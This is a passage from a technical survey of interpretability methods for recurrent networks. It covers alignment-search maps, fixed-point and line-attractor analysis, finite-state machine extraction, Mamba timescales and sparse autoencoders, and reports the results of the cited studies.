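Distributed alignment search learns a rotation. If it were allowed to learn more flexible maps, it could confirm almost any hypothesis about how a network works. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, for any network and any algorithm that gives the same answers, some invertible map makes the network pass the interchange test. One assumption is that every input leads to a distinct state. A powerful enough map can then act as a lookup table that identifies both inputs from their states and writes in whatever state produces the desired output.

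Their experiments, on networks without recurrence, show that such maps can be learned. The task was to name the recipient in sentences where one of two people gives something to the other. A non-linear map reached 100% on language models with random weights, even though these models can't do the task. Rotations came close to a perfect score only after the model had been trained. As with probes, running the same search on an untrained copy shows how much of the score comes from the search itself.

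Linear maps can also be too flexible. In a version of Grant, Goodman and McClelland's counting task where items and responses used the same symbol, a rotation fitted the GRUs poorly. A general linear map, which can stretch the state as well as rotate it, scored above 95% both for a program with one counter that goes up and then down and for a program with two counters that only go up. The single counter is the difference between the other two, so a linear map can convert one description into the other, and the score doesn't distinguish them.

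*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) examines how training objectives inflate the effects of learned swaps, and compares those swaps with a swap of the whole state. With film reviews, for instance, it measures how much each kind of swap between two reviews changes a transformer's odds of "terrible" over "great". If a learned swap changed the odds more than the whole-state swap did, some of its effect would have to come from something other than the review being swapped in.

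This probably doesn't undermine the onion result. The magnitude edit is a non-linear description of the state, but for 48 units it has only 1,632 learned numbers, about as many as the linear search that failed (1,128 for the rotation and 480 for assigning coordinates to positions). The edit also did poorly where it should have, with only 41% in the 64-unit networks without feedback.

Sutter and colleagues point out that their proof doesn't cover inputs that the map was not fitted on, and a lookup table should fail on new combinations. McCoy and colleagues tested new combinations in language models by fitting their formula to sentences in which "scientist" never appeared as the subject. The formula still worked when "scientist" was the subject.

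## Fixed points and the movement of the state

An intervention tests whether a network uses a chosen part of its state. One way to choose that part is to look at how long disturbances to the state last. If one disturbance fades within two steps and another persists for two hundred, the second is a better candidate for something the network remembers. Researchers can calculate these lifetimes from the trained weights by finding the network's fixed points, where its state stops changing, and studying how the state moves near them.

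### Finding where the state stops

Suppose the input stays constant at $x$. A fixed point is a hidden state that the update $F$ leaves unchanged. To find such states, Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, minimise a function that measures how far the state moves. For a network that updates in steps, it is

$$q(h) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|F(h,x) - h\|^2$$

1. Run the trained network on its task and save some of the states it passes through.
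2. Start from one saved state, leave the weights and the input alone, and adjust the state by gradient descent to lower $q$.
3. Keep the result if $q$ is practically zero (a fixed point) or merely very small (a slow point).
4. Repeat from hundreds of other saved states.

Starting the search from saved states keeps it near the region where the network operates. Minimising $q$ finds saddles as well as stable fixed points, whereas letting the network run would find only the stable ones. Saddles pull the state in along most directions and push it away along a few.

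Near a fixed point $h^*$, the update is almost linear. A small disturbance $\delta$ changes at each step by

$$\delta_t \approx J\,\delta_{t-1}, \qquad J_{ij} = \frac{\partial F_i}{\partial h_j}$$

Each eigenvalue $\lambda$ of $J$ is the factor by which one pattern of disturbance, called a mode, grows or shrinks per step. The time constant, the number of steps a mode takes to shrink to 37% of its original size, is $|1/\ln|\lambda||$.

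| Eigenvalue | Steps to halve a disturbance | Left after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 693 | 99% |
| 0.99 | 69 | 90% |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 35% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.1% |

Complex eigenvalues mean that the disturbance also rotates. The two-unit network that rotated its state by 90 degrees and scaled it by 0.9 has eigenvalues $\pm 0.9i$.

A small eigenvalue doesn't rule out memory. A network with one unit and the update $h_t = \tanh(2h_{t-1})$ has fixed points at 0 and at about ±0.957. At 0 the eigenvalue is 2, so a small positive state grows towards 0.957 and a small negative one falls towards −0.957. At both of those points the eigenvalue is about 0.17, so a small disturbance shrinks to about a sixth of its size at every step. Yet the network retains the sign of a nonzero starting state for ever, because the sign determines which of the two points the state settles at.

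Sussillo and Barak found the same arrangement in a network of 1,000 units that had to remember the sign of the latest pulse on each of three channels. Their search from 600 starting states found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each combination of three signs. Another 16 were saddles with a single unstable direction. When they raised the strength of one pulse in small steps, the state passed closer and closer to a saddle and then switched to a different memory. The last two points had four unstable directions each, and the paths leading away from them had "no obvious utility", so the task may not need them.

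Slow points matter because a network only has to hold a value until the end of its task. Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 100 units to output the average of the last two pulses, which requires storing two numbers. Their search found a plane of slow points but only two true fixed points. At every slow point, two modes barely decayed and the other 98 decayed quickly. The state drifted along the plane over about 1,000 seconds of simulated time, while a trial lasted about 30 seconds. A search that accepted only exact fixed points would have missed nearly all of the plane that stores the two numbers.

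### A line that adds up good and bad words

*Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) applies the method to networks that classify whether a review is positive. It covers four network designs trained on three collections of reviews. Its main example is an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, which average about 175 words.

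In the trained LSTM, the two or three largest principal components held about 90% of the variance. The activity of an untrained LSTM reading the same 1,000 reviews spread over many more directions, so the low dimensionality came from training. With no input, the trained network's state almost stopped moving within a few steps. The search found about 500 near-fixed points along a line that pointed the same way as the readout weights. The state moves onto such a line, called a line attractor, from the sides and then stays where it lands. Words like "delicious" pushed the state towards one end and words like "mediocre" towards the other, while neutral words barely moved it.

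The linear approximation gives the effect that a word $x$ still has on the state $k$ steps later:

$$\sum_a \lambda_a^k\; r_a\,(\ell_a \cdot J_{\text{inp}}\,x)$$

Here $J_{\text{inp}}\,x$ is the immediate push from the word. The vector $\ell_a$ measures how much of that push enters mode $a$, and $r_a$ is the direction in which the mode stores it. The slowest mode had a time constant of about 1,000 words, so it keeps about 84% of a push over a 175-word review. The next two had time constants of about 100 words and keep about 17%. The other modes fade faster. For the slowest mode, $r_1$ pointed along the line, and $\ell_1 \cdot J_{\text{inp}}\,x$ had opposite signs for good and bad words and was close to zero for neutral words, so the network was in effect counting good and bad words.

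The linear approximation was only partly successful as a substitute for the network. Its error over a single step was about 10% of the state's length. These errors built up over a whole review, and Maheswaranathan and colleagues say the resulting accuracy was much worse than the LSTM's, but give no figure. A linear model that they trained directly on the task came within about 3% of the LSTM, so a linear model can do most of this task, and the poor accuracy came from the approximation.

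A classifier that ignores word order is a useful baseline, because a line attractor that only counts words can't do much better. On Yelp, this classifier scored 93.4%, compared with 95.1% for the LSTM and 95.8% for the GRU. On the IMDB film reviews, it scored 88.5%, higher than all four recurrent designs, the best of which scored 88.0%. Counting words therefore accounts for most of these networks' accuracy, but it doesn't explain the roughly two points that the LSTM and GRU gained over the classifier on Yelp.

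The line of attractors is also specific to questions with two answers. According to *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026), the attractors of a classifier with $N$ categories typically form a simplex of $N-1$ dimensions, which is a triangle for three categories and a tetrahedron for four.

### When fast-fading activity is signal

The missing two points were in activity that a search for long-lasting modes would discard. In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) shuffled the words of the test reviews, and their Yelp GRU lost about 4 points of accuracy. The network was therefore using word order, which matters for phrases such as "not bad".

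To find out how, they measured how much each of the 10,000 most common words changes the network's sensitivity to the next word. Most words hardly change it, but "not", "never" and "extremely" do. These words push the state off the line, and it takes 5 to 10 steps to return. Until it does, the next word has a different effect, so "great" counts for less after "not" and for more after "extremely". The pushes lie almost entirely in one plane and fade along its two axes with average time constants of 2.6 and 4.3 words, so the faster component halves in less than two words.

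When the researchers removed the state's component in this plane at every step, the network stopped handling these phrases properly but still added up the good and bad words. An analyst would have had reason to ignore the plane, because activity in it fades quickly and it lies outside the state's two largest principal components. The learned starting state also lies partly in the plane, and it makes the first words of a review count for more. Removing only the part of the starting state in the plane reduced the number of correctly classified test reviews by 68, or 0.17 points, while removing the part in a random plane caused no reduction.

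They then added the effect to the classifier that ignores word order by giving certain words an exponentially decaying influence on later words. Its accuracy rose from 93.57% to 95.63%, closing about 90% of the gap to the GRU's 95.84%.

A component that fades quickly is still signal if the network uses it before it is gone, either through the readout or, as here, by changing the effect of the next input. In the best delay-3 networks, for example, only about 9% of each number is left when it is due, and the readout has a large enough weight to compensate. Whether a time constant is long enough therefore depends on how long the task needs the information. A component with a time constant of three words fades far too quickly to retain the opening of a review, but it lasts long enough to negate an adjective.

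### When the eigenvalues mislead

The table of lifetimes above assumes that a disturbance lies along a single mode. If the modes point in nearly the same direction, a disturbance can grow even though every mode shrinks. For example, take

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 4 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both eigenvalues are 0.5, but a disturbance of 1 in unit 2 becomes 4 in unit 1 at the next step. Unit 1 then takes the values 4, 3, 2 and 1.25, and falls below 1 at the sixth step. Mathematicians call such a matrix non-normal. The memory chains that Qian and Pehlevan found under an activity penalty rely on this kind of growth.

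In *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve*, Hannagan (2026) found strong growth of this kind in a trained image classifier with 4,096 units, which processes each image in 50 internal steps. The network also has a slower memory that changes at every step, so Hannagan held that memory constant at each step and searched for the corresponding fixed point. The search converged for 3,055 of 3,072 combinations of image and step. The largest eigenvalue was typically 0.15, yet some disturbances typically grew to 3.2 times their size in one step. The fixed point moved as the memory changed, and the state stayed one step behind it. On average, the state was a distance of 5.9 from the previous step's fixed point and 41.4 from the current one.

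Untrained control networks with random recurrent weights also had stable fixed points throughout, so the existence of these points is not evidence that training built anything. However, training raised the ratio of the largest growth to the largest eigenvalue from about 7 to about 23. Hannagan leaves open what the network uses this growth for.

It is also hard to decide which fixed point to use for a given state. Researchers usually take the nearest, but only by convention. Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, instead train the RNN together with a linear model that switches between fixed points and a second small network that picks the point. Penalties during training keep the RNN and the linear model close. On the three-channel memory task, the linear model ran through whole trials with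 much less error than the standard approximation, even though the standard approximation restarted from the true state at every step. However, the penalties also push the RNN towards solutions that a switching linear model can describe, so the method does not help to analyse a network that has already been trained.

### Noise that keeps the state moving

In some networks, switching off the injected noise also stops the computation. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) trained RNNs to imitate random processes that switch between a few modes, each with its own probabilities for three output symbols. The simplest process had two modes and a 5% chance of switching at each step. The networks' only input was a fresh set of random numbers at each step.

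Without input, the trained networks always settled at a single fixed point, not at a separate stable one for each mode, as one might expect. With the random input, the state moved around a closed orbit, which was wider when the input varied more. In the two-mode network, the state moved slowly through a region where one symbol was likely, then crossed quickly to the region for the other. Two groups of three units triggered these crossings. The random input accumulated in larger groups of units until it pushed one of the groups of three past its ReLU threshold. After that, the state followed nearly the same path regardless of the input.

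Silencing a trio of units kept the state in its current region, as did cutting off the random input to the larger group that drives the trio. Cutting off the random input to other units left the switching intact. Doubling a trio's activity made the state overshoot.

An analyst who switched off the noise would therefore find one resting point and nothing to explain the two modes. Torre and colleagues write that linearising around this point offers "limited insight". This result was likely given the task, because only the random input could make the state switch at unpredictable times. A network that reads text has no such input, so the case is weak evidence about language models. Still, an analyst should study a network both with the noise it had in training and without it.

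### Two mechanisms with the same output

Kurtkaya, Dinc and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs*, trained more than 35,000 networks on variants of a task in which the network sees one of two cues, waits, and then responds on the matching channel. The researchers found two solutions. In the first, the state moves slowly past a line of slow points during the delay, reaches the region that produces the response, and comes to rest. The second uses a limit cycle, a closed loop that nearby states join and follow indefinitely. The state passes through the response region once per lap, even though nothing in the tasks repeats.

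Both solutions make units fire one after another during the trial, so recordings that stop at the end of the trial may not distinguish them. If the network keeps running, the first solution settles and the second produces the response again.

Longer delays and higher learning rates favoured limit cycles. So did requiring a short silence after the response, which left hardly any networks with slow points. In a simple model that explains the effect of the delay, the highest learning rate at which training still works falls with the fourth to fifth power of the delay for slow points, but only with the second to third power for limit cycles. Doubling the delay therefore lowers that limit by a factor of 16 to 32 for slow points and 4 to 8 for limit cycles. Some networks changed from slow points to a limit cycle during training. Runs can therefore agree because they used the same learning rate.

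A search for fixed points may find a point inside a limit cycle, but it can't find one on the cycle itself, because the state never stops there. Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 200 units to produce a sine wave at any of 51 frequencies, set by a constant input. For each frequency, they found a fixed point in the middle of the loop, with two unstable directions. The speed of rotation around this point matched the wave's frequency, although the state itself stayed far from it.

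Other computations happen while the state is still moving, before it nears any fixed point. Pellegrino and Chadwick (2025), in *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations*, proved that if the inputs can vary in $m$ ways, the state stays on a surface of at most $m+1$ dimensions, with the extra one for time. They calculated how far the state moves when each input changes slightly. In a network that had to judge one of two noisy signals and ignore the other, the surface gradually contracted along the irrelevant signal. In a network that had to recall several items in order, the surface changed shape when it was time to recall each item. An item can have a small effect on the state at one moment and a large one later, so an analyst who measures the effect only once might dismiss it as noise.

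### Why language is harder

All these methods are easiest to apply when the input is constant or absent. In a language model, each word applies a different update with its own fixed points, and the next word arrives before the state can reach them. Maheswaranathan and colleagues could replace the input with zero because the average word vector in their networks was almost exactly zero and most words had little effect. A model that predicts the next word has to respond to nearly every word. The bound of $m+1$ dimensions doesn't help either, because a passage of fifty words can vary in far more ways than a typical state has units.

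The number of fixed points is another obstacle. The three-channel memory needed eight stable points. A network that stored 20 independent yes-or-no facts in the same way would need $2^{20}$, or about a million, and a list of them would explain very little. The search may also miss some fixed points.

State-space models avoid part of the problem. With constant input, a Mamba layer has just one fixed point, because its update is linear in the previous state, and its eigenvalues can be read directly from the weights. Yamamoto, Isono and colleagues (2026), in *Timesteps of Mamba Align with Human Reading Times*, read the eigenvalues this way for a 24-layer model. An eigenvalue $a$ multiplies its part of the memory by $a^{\Delta_t}$ at each token, where the layer computes the timestep $\Delta_t$ from the input. With $a = 0.5$, a value halves in one token if $\Delta_t$ is 1 and in 100 tokens if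 it stays at 0.01. The weights therefore give the order in which a layer's memories fade, but how fast they fade depends on the text. *Infrared Universality of Collective Dynamics across Transformer and State-Space Architectures* (2026) warns against equating these built-in timescales with those of the whole Mamba block, which contains further transformations.

Most layers in the model took larger timesteps at the start of a sentence, which erases earlier information from their states. Layers 16 and 17 didn't, and they had more eigenvalues near 0.5, while those of the model as a whole clustered near 0. To test whether these layers carry long-range memory, Yamamoto and colleagues held the state of one layer at a time at zero and had the model repeat a six-digit number from the start of a long text. With layer 17 zeroed, the model always failed, even at 600 tokens. But it also always failed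 with layer 0 zeroed, and zeroing layer 7 or 13 clearly hurt performance too. The researchers acknowledge that such layers may simply be necessary for processing text at all.

Fixed points are better defined in looped language models, which pass a text through the same block of layers many times before predicting the next word, because every pass receives the same input. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) reports that the states in one such model, Huginn, approach approximate fixed points, though after different numbers of passes for different tokens. In other looped models, the states circle without settling. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) leaves open whether this circling does useful work or is a slowly fading mode that only delays the end of the computation. One could test this by damping the rotation, leaving the rest of the state alone, and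 checking whether the answers change.

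## Reducing the state to a finite-state machine

Some tasks need very little memory. Checking that a string of 0s and 1s never contains three 0s in a row, for example, only requires knowing whether the string so far ends in no 0s, one 0 or two 0s, or has already failed. A finite-state machine for this task has those four states and a rule for moving between them on each symbol. A trained RNN may do the same task with a hidden state made of many continuous numbers. An analyst can group nearby hidden states, treat each group as one state of a machine, and dismiss the differences within a group as unused activity. Researchers have done this since the early 1990s, and the hard part is deciding how finely to group the states.

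### Cutting the state space into a grid

Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained small networks to accept or reject strings of 0s and 1s. Their units take values between 0 and 1. The extraction method works as follows:

1. Divide the range of each unit into $q$ equal intervals, which cuts the space of $N$ units into $q^N$ cells.
2. From the network's starting state, feed in a 0 and, separately, a 1, and note which cells the new states fall into.
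3. Repeat this from every newly reached cell, using the first hidden state that landed there to represent the whole cell. Stop when no symbol leads to a new cell.
4. Mark each cell as accepting or rejecting, and merge cells that no continuation of the string could tell apart.

In their worked example, the state space of a two-unit network with $q = 3$ is divided into nine cells, and the network visits six of them. Merging these leaves the four states that the rule about 0s requires.

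Different values of $q$ can give different machines, even after merging. Omlin and Giles kept the machines that classified every training string correctly and chose the smallest, which in their experiments always came from the smallest $q$ that worked. They tested this choice on strings from a random ten-state machine, using 25 networks of eight units for each size of training set. These are the error rates on strings of 1,000 symbols.

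| Training strings | Network | Smallest consistent machine | Other consistent machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.59% | 0.02% | 4.41% |
| 700 | 7.68% | 0.92% | 6.79% |
| 300 | 25.89% | 12.39% | 24.93% |
| 100 | 47.47% | 37.38% | 40.82% |

The machine can be more accurate than the network because the network's state drifts. In *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks* (1996), Omlin and Giles attribute errors on long strings to the instability of the network's learned states. The machine in effect resets the state to the cell's representative at every step, so small deviations can't build up.

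These numbers measure agreement with the language, though, not with the network. A machine that is wrong 0.02% of the time must disagree with a network that is wrong 4.59% of the time on at least 4.57% of strings. The drift changes the network's answers, so removing it makes sense for finding the rule but not for predicting the network's mistakes.

### Clusters instead of cells

A grid becomes unmanageable as the number of units grows. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) instead used k-means, which places $K$ centres among the recorded states and assigns each state to the nearest. They kept only the most frequent transition for each cluster and symbol. They tested the method on the Tomita grammars, a standard benchmark of seven simple languages of 0s and 1s. For each language, they trained ten networks and ran the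 extraction with every $K$ from 3 to 15.

On average, the extracted machine classified every test string correctly in 75% of these runs. The rate was 100% for the language of strings containing only 1s, and 50% for one in which an odd run of 1s must be followed by an even run of 0s. The machine for the second language needed six states, so $K$ = 3, 4 and 5 could not work. Larger values of $K$ did much better, because merging removes surplus clusters but can't separate states that a cluster has already mixed. *A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018) repeated the extraction with several kinds of RNN and found that for most of them, it got worse as the language became more complex.

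Wang and colleagues found that, on the language of strings without three 0s in a row, networks that were right on every test string of up to 15 symbols were right on fewer than 1% of 200-symbol strings, while the machines extracted from those networks were right on all of them. This result needs care because only about one random string in 17 million of that length avoids three 0s in a row. The networks were evidently accepting almost everything, and a machine that rejected every long string would have scored as well as the extracted machines.

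### Kolen's objection

Kolen argued in *Fool's Gold* (1993) that these machines can be products of how the hidden states are grouped. One of his examples is a network of three tanh units that runs without input and outputs A or B depending on the sign of one unit. He started it from 1,000 points inside a ball of radius 0.01. By the seventh step the points no longer all gave the same output, and by the fiftieth they had spread over the whole region in which the network's state moves. A machine that treats the ball as one state therefore needs random transitions to A or B, although the network is deterministic. Grouping the states into smaller cells delays the divergence in outputs but does not prevent it.

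Kolen's other argument is that the complexity of the machine depends on how the analyst divides the space. A network with one unit is enough to see this. Let

$$h_t = 0.5\,h_{t-1} + 0.5\,x_t$$

where each input $x_t$ is +1 or −1. Then $h_t = 0.5x_t + 0.25x_{t-1} + 0.125x_{t-2} + \dots$, which always lies between −1 and 1. The newest symbol decides the sign of $h_t$, the one before decides which half of that side it falls in, and so on.

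| Equal cells | States in the machine | What a state records |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | the last symbol |
| 4 | 4 | the last two symbols |
| 8 | 8 | the last three symbols |

The network hasn't changed between the rows. Its apparent memory grows by one symbol each time the analyst doubles the number of cells.

Dividing the state's range into three cells, with boundaries at −1/3 and 1/3, gives a different kind of machine, a counter with three levels. An input of +1 moves the state up one cell, or leaves it where it is if it is already in the high cell, and −1 moves it down in the same way. If the inputs alternate forever, the state can keep moving between the lower two levels or between the upper two, so no fixed number of recent inputs is always enough to determine it.

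The correct machine depends on the readout. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (Marzouk, 2020) gives the standard definition, due to Nerode, in which two histories lead to the same state exactly when adding any continuation to both gives the same answer. If the one-unit network accepts a string when $h > 0$, only the last symbol matters, and merging equivalent states reduces the four-state and eight-state machines to two states. The three-cell machine fails because its middle cell contains both accepted and rejected states. If the network accepts when $h > 1/3$, the three-level counter is exactly right and the other machines are wrong on some strings. If the output is $h$ itself, no finite machine is exact, and doubling the number of cells halves the largest error.

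Merging therefore answers much of the objection when the network gives yes-or-no answers and the cells are fine enough, but it doesn't address sensitivity to small differences. Wang and colleagues responded to that point by giving each network a different random starting state, and found that the starting state hardly mattered once $K$ was large enough. This shows that training copes with different starting points, but not what happens to two nearby states within one network, which was Kolen's concern.

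Kolen did accept extracting a machine from a network in one case, when the aim is to find a machine and the engineer will throw the network away afterwards. It then doesn't matter how faithfully the machine describes the network.

### Splitting a group only when the output requires it

*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) groups a network's hidden states according to how the network classifies strings. The method starts with all hidden states in one group. Angluin's L* algorithm (1987) runs the network on selected strings and constructs the smallest machine that fits the resulting classifications. The method then steps through this machine and the grouped network side by side.

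Suppose the strings $u$ and $v$ bring the network into the same group but bring the machine to different states. Since the machine has no redundant states, there is some continuation $s$ for which it accepts one of $us$ and $vs$ and rejects the other. The grouping implies that both get the same answer. Running both strings through the network settles the matter. If the machine was wrong, the misclassified string goes back to L* as a counterexample. If the grouping was too coarse, a classifier splits the group in two. (The first split is more aggressive and cuts along ten units, because a single group makes it too easy to accept a tiny machine.)

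The analyst therefore does not choose a fixed grid, and every state in the final machine is based on strings that the network treats differently. This addresses Kolen's complaint about invented states, but the method can still miss states. In one run, it accepted a two-state machine that matched the LSTM poorly.

The method recovered all seven Tomita languages from GRUs with two layers of 100 units, in under two seconds each. Weiss and colleagues also trained 54 GRUs and LSTMs on random languages, and for 36 of them the extracted machine was identical to the one that generated the language. For GRUs trained on random ten-state languages over three symbols, the extracted machines agreed with their networks at least 99.8% of the time on average, even on strings of 1,000 symbols. On the same networks, a grid with only two intervals per unit had not produced a complete machine after 1,000 seconds,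 and the partial machines often had more than 60,000 states. The partial machines agreed with the network more than 99% of the time on the strings they covered, but with at least $2^{50}$ cells available, each hidden state may have had its own cell.

Balanced brackets are a harder test because no finite machine can handle unlimited nesting. Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU and an LSTM on brackets nested up to 11 deep, with letters in between. The machine extracted from each network agreed with it on 99.98% of the training strings. When L* used random strings to find counterexamples instead, agreement was 87.12% for the GRU and 94.19% for the LSTM. Grouping the states by k-means, with up to 100 clusters, never produced a machine that matched brackets correctly to any depth.

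Each counterexample added one more level of nesting to the machine extracted from the GRU, up to eight. The search then found an unbalanced string that the GRU accepted, although the GRU had made no errors on its 44,600 training strings. An LSTM trained to recognise simple email addresses made no errors on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings, yet the search found within seconds that it accepted "25.net". The last machine extracted from the LSTM had 134 states and classified the training strings almost at random. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small machine describes this network. An analyst would have been wrong to assume that the LSTM followed the email rule or that its remaining activity was unused.

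In *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*, Jacobsson, Frank and Federici also divide the states by what the network does with them, and apply their method to a network that predicts language.

### From a list of states to variables

A correct list of states can still be a poor explanation. A network that adds the last two numbers it has read, each from 0 to 99, needs 10,000 states but only two variables. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents MIPS, a system that looks for such variables and writes a program.

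MIPS first searches for a small RNN that gets every test example right. It then changes the axes of the hidden state to make the weights as simple as possible without changing the outputs, and clusters the states. If the cluster centres form a regular lattice, it represents each centre as a set of integers. For example, if a single unit has centres at 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, every gap is a multiple of 1.5, so the centres are 0.2 plus 1.5 times 1, 2, 4 and 5. If there are $2^b$ clusters, MIPS can instead label them with $b$ bits. Finally, it searches for short formulas that reproduce the transitions and prints them as Python code.

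In a network that adds two binary numbers, 10,000 hidden states fell into four tight clusters, one for each combination of output bit and carry bit. The change of axes matters just as much. Without it, the code for a network that adds the last five numbers had five entangled variables and constants such as 190, 472 and 480. With it, the code passes each number down a row of five variables and adds them up. The constants were specific to that run, and the readout had been compensating for them.

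MIPS produced a fully correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. The researchers had removed tasks that their RNNs couldn't learn perfectly, so the other 30 failures happened during extraction. In some, the hidden states nearly formed a lattice, but irregularities led MIPS to assign the wrong integer to a few states, so no short formula fit the resulting table. Networks that had to report the most frequent number so far used continuous quantities, which don't form a lattice.

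MIPS also failed on addition modulo 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8. These tasks need only four to eight states, so a failure is weak evidence that a network has no finite-state structure. MIPS is also limited by its search for bit labels. Four bits can label 16 states in $16!$ ways, or about 21 trillion, which may be why MIPS solved the parity of the last three bits but not of the last four.

### What no method can guarantee

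Every agreement rate above comes from testing a sample of strings. *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2020) proves that no algorithm can replace such tests by deciding, for every language model made of one recurrent ReLU layer, whether a given probabilistic finite-state machine is equivalent to it. The proof relies on the ability of such networks to imitate any computer program if their numbers have unlimited precision. They can store a whole string in the digits of one unit's value, much as the one-unit network stores its entire past in $h$.

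Limiting string length makes the problem solvable in principle, but it is still NP-hard, even to approximate the largest difference between the two models' probabilities. No known method solves all large instances of an NP-hard problem quickly. Marzouk and de la Higuera note that this result extends easily to LSTMs and to networks with limited precision.

These are worst cases, and a particular trained network may be easy to check. Limited precision makes every real network a finite-state machine, but this doesn't help in practice because the number of states can be enormous. A GRU with 650 units of 32 bits each has up to $2^{20{,}800}$ states.

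### Hidden Markov models

A language model outputs probabilities, so the matching finite-state machine is a hidden Markov model, in which each state has its own probabilities for the next state and for the observed data. Krakovna and Doshi-Velez (2016), in *Increasing the Interpretability of Recurrent Neural Networks Using Hidden Markov Models*, fitted a 20-state hidden Markov model to the hidden states of an LSTM that reads text character by character. They chose 20 because the first 20 principal components explained almost all of the variance.

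They then used this model to predict the next character and compared it with a 20-state model fitted directly to the text. The scores are average log probabilities, so higher is better. On Shakespeare, the model of the LSTM scored −2.74 and the model of the text −2.50, equivalent to typical probabilities of 6.5% and 8.2% for the correct character. On newspaper text, the scores were −2.58 and −2.28. An LSTM with only five units scored −2.41 on Shakespeare, so the grouping lost much of the information the network used for prediction. This is probably because the model groups hidden states by their position, and two states can be close together but lead to different predictions.

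The same researchers also gave the text model's state probabilities to the LSTM's readout. On Shakespeare, this raised the score of a five-unit LSTM from −2.41 to −2.26, but it raised the score of a 20-unit LSTM only from −2.03 to −2.02. The larger LSTM had probably already learned most of what the Markov model could add.

### Networks trained to have discrete states

Another approach is to train the network so that its states need little rounding afterward. According to Omlin and Giles, Zeng and colleagues (1993) replaced the smooth squashing function with a staircase when the network classified strings, and used the smooth version only to compute weight changes. Das and Mozer built DOLCE, which assumes that the network's actual state is one of a finite set of true states plus an error caused by inaccurate weights, and estimates the most probable true state as part of training. Both groups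 reported better results on new strings, but Omlin and Giles object that such networks may be harder to train. Kolen adds that a staircase network clusters its states only because its units can't take other values.

*A2* (2019) describes a later method by Koul, which inserts a discrete-valued bottleneck into a network that chooses actions and then extracts a finite-state machine. Networks like these are easier to interpret, but they are weak evidence about how an ordinary RNN arranges its states.

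### Recurring paths

Wu, Alaniz and colleagues (*Discovering Chunks in Neural Embeddings for Interpretability*, 2025) look for repeated sequences of states. They cluster each unit's values separately and write the hidden state as a string of cluster numbers. They then merge strings that often follow one another into longer "chunks", much as a tokenizer merges letters into word pieces. In a small RNN that had learned to predict sequences containing the pattern ABCD, a lookup table from these strings to the input letters made no errors on the test set.

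That score is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the current letter enters the state directly and even an untrained network might reveal it. Two other results are stronger evidence. The trained network had more distinct chunks than an untrained one when the same letters could appear in different words that call for different predictions, such as AB alone and AB inside ABCD. Wu and colleagues also replaced the network's memory with the centre of a cluster, and the next output changed as predicted. Using the centre removes the variation within the cluster, so in those cases the network didn't need that variation for its next output. The method suits only networks with few units, because the number of possible strings grows exponentially with the number of units. For a large transformer, they used other methods.

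### Where a finite machine is the wrong target

*Representation Beyond Finite States*, by Wiles, Blair and Bodén, describes RNNs that learn to predict languages that no finite-state machine can recognise, such as strings with a run of one symbol followed by an equally long run of another. The networks do this through the movement of their hidden state, and some generalise in ways that a finite-state machine can't. A machine extracted from one of these networks would fail at some string length, which would depend on how the hidden states were grouped.

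Dividing a continuous total into discrete states causes an error that is harder to notice. The LSTM that Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained on Yelp reviews adds up good and bad words along a line. Suppose a mildly positive word moves the state by 0.1 and an analyst cuts the line into cells 0.5 wide. If the middle of each cell represents the whole cell, one such word isn't enough to reach the next cell, so the machine stays in the same state. After twenty of these words in a row, the network's state has moved by 2, but the machine is still in the state where it started.

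## Sparse dictionaries for recurrent language models

A finite-state machine lists whole states, which suits a network that stores only a few bits. A language model may represent thousands of features in any combination, so it has too many states to list. A sparse autoencoder instead describes each state as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that each entry corresponds to one feature. Researchers developed the method mainly on transformers, but some now apply it to recurrent models, both to the vectors that pass between layers and to the memory.

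### How a sparse autoencoder works

The encoder turns a vector $h$ into a much longer list of coefficients $z$, and the decoder rebuilds the vector from them:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one dictionary entry, a direction in the space of $h$. The function $\sigma$ sets most coefficients to zero, and the entries with nonzero coefficients are called active. Training minimises the reconstruction error $\|h-\hat h\|^2$ under a rule that keeps $z$ sparse, such as an L1 penalty on the coefficients. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) used the TopK rule, which keeps the $k$ largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher chooses the sparsity directly. They trained a dictionary of 16 million entries on GPT-4.

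The pentagon that Elhage and colleagues found shows why sparsity matters. Five features share two units, but principal component analysis can find at most two directions. If only feature 2 is active, with value 1, the state is (0.31, 0.95). The same state is also 1.62 times feature 1 plus 1.62 times feature 3. The coefficients in the second description add up to 3.24 instead of 1, so a penalty on their sum favours the correct description. The method works only if the features are directions and few are active at once. A code that stores position as scale, like that of the small GRUs, violates the first condition.

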